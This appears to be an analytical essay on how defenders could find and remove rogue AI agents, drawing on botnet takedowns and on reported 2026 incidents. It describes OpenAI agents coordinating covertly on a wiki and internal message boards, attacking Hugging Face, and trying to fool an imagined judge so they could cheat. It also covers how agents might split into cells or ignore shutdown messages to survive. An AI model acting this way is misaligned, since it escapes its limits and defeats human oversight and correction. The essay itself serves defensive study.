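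Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that OpenAI called the incident a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions. OpenAI did not say when it learned of the incident, and it denied a Reuters report that its legal advisers had resisted a wider investigation. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

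Within hours of the first report, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was finding more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* explains that he gave the published posts to his AI agent and told it to search for their odd names and repeated phrases. His group of volunteers has traced likely activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these finds are only a handful of posts, and many lack independent confirmation or a link to any company.

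*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes nearly 30 edits on a chemistry teacher's wiki and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis and burdened its servers with millions of requests (Januschewsky, 2026, *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*).

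These searches support the claim that defenders can find the agents' channel. The names and phrases that helped agents recognise one another also helped outsiders recognise them. But the outsiders found the wiki only after the agents had largely stopped using it, and a defender who wants to plant messages has to find the channel while agents are still reading it.

### Erasing the board did not keep it down

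The other incident was larger. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found they could leave messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from two non-profit groups, examined more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files.

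Earlier agents had already used the server this way. On 6 July OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased their messages, and restarted its experiments the next day. By the afternoon of 8 July new agents had set up another message board. About five hours after that board appeared, an agent that did not know about it started a second one, which became the main channel. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

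A message board therefore fails the fourth test for a chokepoint, because agents can replace it too quickly. These agents did not need an address from the earlier group. They were copies of the same or similar models, had similar problems, and arrived at the same solution independently. They also understood one another's terse messages with very little explanation, which METR suggests was because they had so much in common.

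One coordinator took over from an agent that had less time left and passed on its notes. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 agents sampled at random had received work that originated with it. Defenders might therefore do more damage by impersonating or removing a coordinator than an ordinary member, much as Sality's super peers were more valuable targets than other bots. On 12 July, the attack's eleven most important coordinators all stopped running, and activity fell sharply. But many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, so the fall does not show how much the coordinators mattered.

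### A false belief that misdirected hundreds of agents

A mistake had much the same effect on this board as deliberate poisoning would have. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to generate the code that counted as proof of success, and could have earned a perfect score by submitting it.

Most agents held back because they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated judge would check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI was not using such a judge, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool one.

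The agents did check some claims. When one proposed the method for generating the code, another compared the result with the real code from its own task and confirmed that they matched. The belief about the judge was much harder to test because scoring happened only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down. Some agents left scripts behind to report on the scoring, at some risk to their own results, but the false belief persisted.

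An agent's ability to reason protects it best against claims it can easily test. This gives agents an advantage over bots, which can only check an order's signature. But defenders could choose falsehoods that are hard to check.

Defenders would also have to consider what misled agents might do. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find information there about the judge. Poisoning a bot's peer list usually leaves the bot idle, but giving an agent a false belief may lead it to a target where it does more harm.

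### What signatures can and cannot protect

Agents could also protect themselves by signing their messages, as some of these agents did. Anyone on the board could post under any name. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted as another and triggered an unwanted action, and a different agent worried about deliberate impersonation. An agent then published a public key next to its name and began to sign its messages, so others could check that the messages came from the same sender.

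By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages. That is less than 1% of the roughly 63,000 readable messages from the whole period, but the scheme had existed for less than a day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Even a valid signature proves only that the sender holds a particular key. Nothing on the board showed that the first person or agent to publish a key under a name was genuine, so a defender could have joined with his own key. A more careful group could prevent this by giving each new copy a key signed by its parent when the copy starts. A defender would then have to capture a copy to join.

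Capturing a copy of an agent would reveal more than capturing a bot does, because a bot carries only its operator's public key. Self-directed agents write their own messages, so each needs a secret key to sign them on the machine where it runs. A defender who seizes that machine may be able to copy the key and send messages as that agent. If each copy has its own key, the defender can impersonate only the captured one, and the others can reject its messages once they notice. If all the copies share a key, the defender can impersonate any of them.

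Credentials can also leak without a seizure. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* describes how a social network for AI agents left a database open, allowing anyone who found it to post as any agent on the site.

Agents could rate one another on past accuracy, much as bots in the Sality botnet scored their peers. But defenders' sinkholes earned good scores in Sality by behaving correctly, and a defender could likewise earn the agents' trust by posting accurate information.

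### Decoys and planted text

False messages could affect an agent more than a bot. What a language model does next depends on the text it receives, so a false message can change the agent's plans as well as its contacts.

Most of the evidence comes from decoys (honeypots), which are fake computers, files or passwords that defenders plant for attackers to find. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simulated network, ten times without decoys and ten times against each of three arrangements of decoys. The attacker spent 88% to 92% of its commands on the decoys, the source of the often-quoted figure of about 90%.

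With decoys in place, it stole no data in any of the 30 runs. But it had succeeded in only two of the ten runs without them. If the decoys had made no difference, the chance that both successes would fall in the undefended runs is:

10/40 × 9/39 ≈ 0.06

The study is therefore much better evidence that decoys waste an attacker's effort than that they prevent theft. It also tested only one AI model, which is now old, and Singer and colleagues call the result early. In the same simulated networks, layered decoys delayed one scripted attacker by 49% and another, which already knew the network's layout, by only 2.5%.

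A newer study, *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), used stronger attackers: Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions. An AI model studied each web application in advance and planned fake pages and passwords for it. When a visitor used one of these fakes or tried certain attacks, a router sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

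| Attacker | Tasks | Real targets compromised without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, on new tasks | 20 | 15 | 0 |

In about half of ARTEX's runs against decoys, its attack worked, but on the copy. Only 31 of its first 40 runs against the decoys were valid. The router provided much of the protection, so these results do not measure the effect of deception alone. When an attacker changed its identity, the system also treated it as a new visitor, which could be a serious weakness against a large group of agents.

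Although its instructions were to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks with decoys. Five of those reports correctly labelled something else as a decoy. An agent that shares its findings would pass such errors on to the agents it works with.

A group might have several members check each finding. Suppose that each has a 25% chance of accepting a planted secret, about the rate for ARTEX, and that three of them vote. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

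3 × 0.25<sup>2</sup> × 0.75 + 0.25<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.16

But voting helps only to the extent that the voters make different mistakes. If all three run the same model and fall for the same tricks, the chance stays at 25%.

Decoys may work less well as attackers learn about them. *Rouxii* (2026) found that they misled AI attackers that were unaware of deception but worked far less well on those equipped to reason about it. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) notes that decoys simulated by an AI model tend to lose track of earlier events under long probing, such as the creation of files by the attacker, which may reveal that they are decoys. The messages that spread false findings through a group of agents could also help the group spot these contradictions sooner, and a member that recognised a trap could warn the rest.

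### Would separate cells survive?

Agents could avoid poisoned messages by communicating only with parties they already know. In an online forum debate about rogue AI, one participant argued that agents of roughly human ability could split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells. If each cell had enough labour to develop its own security practices, eliminating all of them might be very hard, even with a concerted worldwide effort. The participant compared them to insurgent groups and networks of hackers, which governments have rarely eliminated completely.

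The argument depends heavily on the cells being different. Suppose that there are 100 cells and that defenders have a 95% chance of finding each one. If finding one cell does not help to find another, the chance of finding them all is:

0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.006

At least one cell would almost certainly survive. But if all the cells had the same habits, so that one method found either all of them or none, the chance of finding them all would be 95%.

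Copies of the same model would probably fall between these extremes. The agents on the wiki reused names and phrases that let volunteers find them elsewhere, and those in the July incident twice invented the same kind of message board. Neither group was trying to build cells with different habits, so a group that did try might do better. But it would have to suppress similarities that come from the model itself, some of which the agents may find hard to notice.

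Isolation can also limit what agents achieve. METR concluded that the July agents reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some put their own tasks at risk to run experiments that gave the others information, which would be pointless for an agent working alone. But METR could not determine how much of the coordination helped the agents rather than distracted them, and the group never found a general way to fool the imagined judge during the period studied.

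A cell could keep many of these benefits by sharing work internally over a private channel, using keys its members received when they started. Since copies of the same model begin with the same knowledge, the cell would mainly lose what other cells discovered later. This weakens the claim that agents must choose between receiving poisoned messages and working alone.

The participant who argued for cells accepted that defenders could limit the scale of such agents and shut them out of most of the world's GPUs, and did not claim that survival alone would make them a serious danger. Another participant replied that the more work the agents did, the easier they would be to detect. A cell that stayed small and quiet might therefore last a long time but do little harm.

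Agents can keep running without talking to the rest of the population, so communication fails the first test for a chokepoint as well as the fourth. Poisoning could still slow a group down or split it into cells, but defenders would then have to find each cell separately.

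## Removing machines one at a time

After defenders find a cell of agents, someone still has to clean or switch off each machine if the cells share nothing that defenders can cut. Researchers wrote a removal program for Storm but could not legally use it on victims' computers, and the team behind Operation Tovar left the cleaning to owners. Since then, police have several times remotely removed malware from other people's computers with a court's approval.

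### Emotet, 2021: a routine update

Emotet was a botnet that spread through spam and installed other criminals' malware, including ransomware. Its bots contacted the operators about every 15 minutes through hacked web servers that relayed their traffic. By late January 2021, police outside the United States had got into the servers behind these relays and replaced the malware stored there with their own file, which bots downloaded as a scheduled update. An FBI affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021) explains that the file changed the bots' encryption keys and gave them a list of police servers to contact instead of the operators'.

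Police had identified about 1.6 million infected computers, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. After 24 days, only about 2,000 American computers had received the file. A computer had to be switched on and contact the right server to get it, and some of the 45,000 may no longer have been infected.

The police also used their control of the servers to remove Emotet. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that bots received a program that would uninstall the malware at 1 p.m. on 25 April, by each computer's clock. About one million machines were still infected then, according to WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021). The program removed the settings and services that ran Emotet, but not other malware Emotet had installed.

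The FBI relied on Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the US rules of criminal procedure, which lets one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. Although foreign police had replaced the file, the FBI asked for warrants in case a court considered the operation a joint one.

### Qakbot, 2023: the operators' own keys

Against Qakbot, which sold ransomware gangs access to company networks, the FBI gave the orders itself. It had got into computers used by the botnet's administrators and learned the encryption keys. In its warrant application, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out four steps:

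1. Identify the infected machines that relayed traffic between the other bots and the operators' servers.
2. Use Qakbot's built-in commands to replace the relay software on those machines with an FBI version, whose new key would lock the operators out.
3. Instruct the relays to send all traffic to an FBI server.
4. When a bot checked in, which happened every one to four minutes, tell it to download an uninstaller.

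Secureworks, which was monitoring the botnet, saw it start to distribute the FBI's uninstaller late on 25 August 2023. *QakBot Takedown Payload Analysis* (Eckardt, 2023) explains that the uninstaller sent Qakbot's own shutdown command to the running malware. That was enough to remove Qakbot because it hid from antivirus software by deleting its file and startup entry while it ran, and the shutdown command did not restore them. Versions from before November 2022 could not process the command that delivered the uninstaller, so they stayed on the machines they had infected.

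The FBI had identified about 700,000 infected computers, including 200,000 in the United States. According to Krebs on Security (2023), it cleaned only tens of thousands of them. The FBI asked for 14 days to distribute its software and for permission to wait another 30 days before telling owners, so that the operators would get no warning.

### PlugX, 2025: a built-in deletion command

PlugX is spying malware, and one version of it, used by a hacking group working for the Chinese state, also copies itself to USB flash drives. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia found the server that controlled this version, and French police had control of the server by July 2024, Courthouse News reported. *Unplugging PlugX*, by Sekoia researchers Aime and Meslay (2024), showed that the malware had a self-deletion command and no reliable way to check who had sent it, so a single reply from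 the server could remove the malware from an infected machine.

Sekoia had seen nearly 2.5 million infections in more than 170 countries, according to Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*. Cleaning them all might have broken local laws, so the company left the decision to each country. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that the operation went ahead in ten countries and sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 addresses. That is about 11 commands per address, so either several machines shared an address or some needed cleaning more than once. An infected flash drive could reinfect a clean machine.

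The FBI obtained nine successive warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 and removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, according to Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025). The first figure is about 9% of the second, but the FBI probably cleaned a larger share of the infected machines because one machine can use many addresses.

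### Why a self-directed agent may offer no such route

All three removals relied on the malware carrying out a command. Emotet's bots installed an update, Qakbot's shut down on command, and PlugX deleted itself. The police could send these commands only because they had captured the operators' servers or keys. Remote removal therefore depended on the command channel, and it is not an option where no such channel exists.

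A self-directed agent has no operator's channel for defenders to capture. Because it reads text, defenders could send it a message telling it to stop, but it could evaluate the message like any other claim and ignore it. A built-in shutdown command would be little use against an agent that can edit its own software, and someone releasing an agent to cause harm would leave the command out.

Software for removing agents would also be harder to test. The FBI tested its Qakbot software extensively and reviewed the code to make sure it would not damage victims' computers. It could do this because thousands of machines ran the same few versions of Qakbot, though the oldest versions still returned an error. If agents rewrite their own code, as the experimental worm built by Guan and colleagues did, every copy may be different.

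### Patching, disconnecting and switching off

Defenders would then need methods that work without the agent's cooperation. The main methods differ in who has to act and how well they work across borders.

| Method | Who must act | How fast | What crosses a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | The software maker, then every owner | Hours or days to write, often weeks to install | The patch, which needs no foreign permission |
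| Disconnection | The internet provider of each infected machine | Minutes, once it knows the address | A warning that the foreign provider can ignore |
| Shutdown by the host | The company that runs the server | Minutes, once it knows which customer | A request or court order, unless the company acts by itself |
| Court-approved access | A judge, the police and someone with a way into the machine | Days for a warrant, weeks or months to reach the machines | The command itself, so police need foreign partners |

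Patching is the easiest method to apply worldwide, but as with WannaCry, it doesn't clean infected machines, and an agent that logs in with a stolen password doesn't need a software flaw. Installing patches can now take much longer than writing them. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems that found and fixed planted flaws took an average of 45 minutes per task. Verizon reported in 2024 that organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Hospitals, for example, cannot simply switch off medical systems to install an update.

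An internet provider can cut off an infected customer or discard traffic to a particular address. This contains an agent but does not remove it. An agent with its own model can keep running and still attack other machines on the local network. Either measure may also disconnect a whole office that shares one address. Some governments want more power to order such measures. A bill in the German Bundestag would let the federal cybersecurity agency order more kinds of service provider to redirect malicious traffic.

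A hosting company has more precise options. It can suspend one customer's account, slow down the GPUs or, if the agent might interfere with the company's software controls, physically cut the power. But an office computer hijacked by an agent has no hosting company, so its owner has to act.

Courts have approved police access to other kinds of machine. In April 2021 the FBI sought permission to remove web shells from hacked Microsoft Exchange email servers (U.S. Department of Justice, 2021, affidavit). A web shell is a small program that lets anyone who can reach it run commands on the server, so police could use it too. Another court-approved operation, in January 2024, neutralised a network of hundreds of routers controlled by Russian military intelligence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet*. But a warrant gives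 police only permission to enter a machine, not the technical means. If an AI agent has closed the security hole it came through, police may have to find the machine's owner and ask for help.

Borders caused different problems in each of the three removals. The FBI's warrant covered only American machines, but its server sent the Qakbot uninstaller to computers in the United States "and elsewhere", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Police from six European countries took part in that operation. For Emotet, it was unclear whether the German uninstaller would also run on American computers. The PlugX operation was the most careful about national law and left out most of the affected countries.

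### A few survivors are enough

Missing a machine during cleanup matters much less with a botnet than with a population of agents, because a leftover agent could start copying itself again. Eckardt considers a leftover Qakbot infection relatively harmless, since it either finds no working server or reaches one that the police control.

Suppose that there are 10,000 copies of an agent, and that their number grows by 10% a day when nobody interferes. These figures are invented, and real growth would slow as suitable machines ran out. If defenders remove 99.9% of the copies in one day and then stop, ten remain. After 73 days there would be:

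10 × 1.1<sup>73</sup> ≈ 10,500

Defenders could instead keep removing a fixed share of the copies every day. To stop the population from growing, that share would have to be at least:

1 − 1/1.1 ≈ 9.1%

The police file reached about 4.4% of the American Emotet machines in 24 days, if the count of 45,000 is right. If agents grew in number by even 1% a day, they would multiply much faster than defenders could remove them at that pace. Patching and stricter checks by hosting companies would slow the growth, so defenders would have to remove a smaller share of the agents each day.

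### RAND's three global options

If agents spread faster than anyone could remove them, a government might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, assesses three, chosen because they could have worldwide reach and the United States might be able to take them alone at short notice. They are meant only for an AI that is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

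One option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in electronics on the ground. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up:

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

That could destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, leaving about 50 volts. Large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. Vermeer thinks there is probably no way to know the real effect without setting off a pulse.

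A warhead would also produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 detonations, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The pulses could cripple the power grids and computers that people would need to respond, while an AI with backups or shielded machines might recover. The attack "would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike", so other nuclear powers might retaliate.

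Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it might not be possible. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest providers withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.
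- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations, nine of them American, operate the 13 root servers at the top of the domain name system. If they all shut down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies expired. But an AI could use numerical addresses, which need no lookup.
- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 active or planned cables, as well as private links and satellites, so some traffic would still get through.

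Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine, and they couldn't coordinate online or send patches and remote commands.

Vermeer's last option is to fight the AI with other AI. He describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete it. Both would need advanced hacking skills. The vermin should ideally have an off-switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. A hunter might need as much independence as its target to win, which would make it hard to control, but the hunter could run on whole data centres while the rogue AI scavenged for computing power.

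He thinks this option is more likely to work than the other two, but still highly speculative. It would also make the legal problems of remote removal much worse, because the hunter would break into machines all over the world without anyone's consent.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan with partners in advance and concentrate on preventing such a crisis. His paper is preliminary and deliberately narrow. It leaves out cutting power to particular data centres and separating networks, which he thinks are likely to be critical parts of a wider strategy. His pessimism therefore applies to what one country could do worldwide at short notice, and much less to coordinated action by hosts, internet providers and police. RAND has also tested how officials might make such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues,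 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants acted as senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

### Is it easier to act before agents spread?

The obvious way to avoid these choices is to act early. A new population of agents might depend on one rented server and one account, which two companies could close in an afternoon. Once copies run on hijacked machines and with many providers in many countries, defenders have to find far more copies and persuade many more people.

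The botnet record only partly supports this argument. Operation Tovar succeeded 32 months after Gameover ZeuS appeared, when the botnet had hundreds of thousands of machines. The Emotet takedown followed more than two years of police work, according to Schneier on Security's *Police Have Disrupted the Emotet Botnet* (2021). Qakbot was 16 years old when the FBI acted. Size did not protect these botnets, because the number of servers and keys that controlled them did not grow in proportion to the number of bots. Defenders also had time to learn how each botnet worked.

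Waiting could also make a takedown harder. While Symantec was testing its attack on ZeroAccess, an update put more than half of the botnet out of its reach. PlugX is a better comparison for agents without a shared chokepoint, because defenders already controlled its server but still had to clean the infected machines. Those machines were spread across more than 170 countries, which was a serious obstacle.

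The record is also biased towards late takedowns. A botnet stopped in its first week rarely gets a name or a detailed study, so nobody knows how many early attempts succeeded. Defenders may miss the early stage, since Palisade's agents copied themselves far faster than companies typically notice an intrusion.

The planners of Operation Tovar had to learn how Gameover ZeuS worked from copies that criminals had already released. Defenders could start earlier against an AI agent that runs on an open-weight model, because they can download the same model and look for its weaknesses before an outbreak. They still wouldn't know what goal someone had given the agent or how it had changed its own software.
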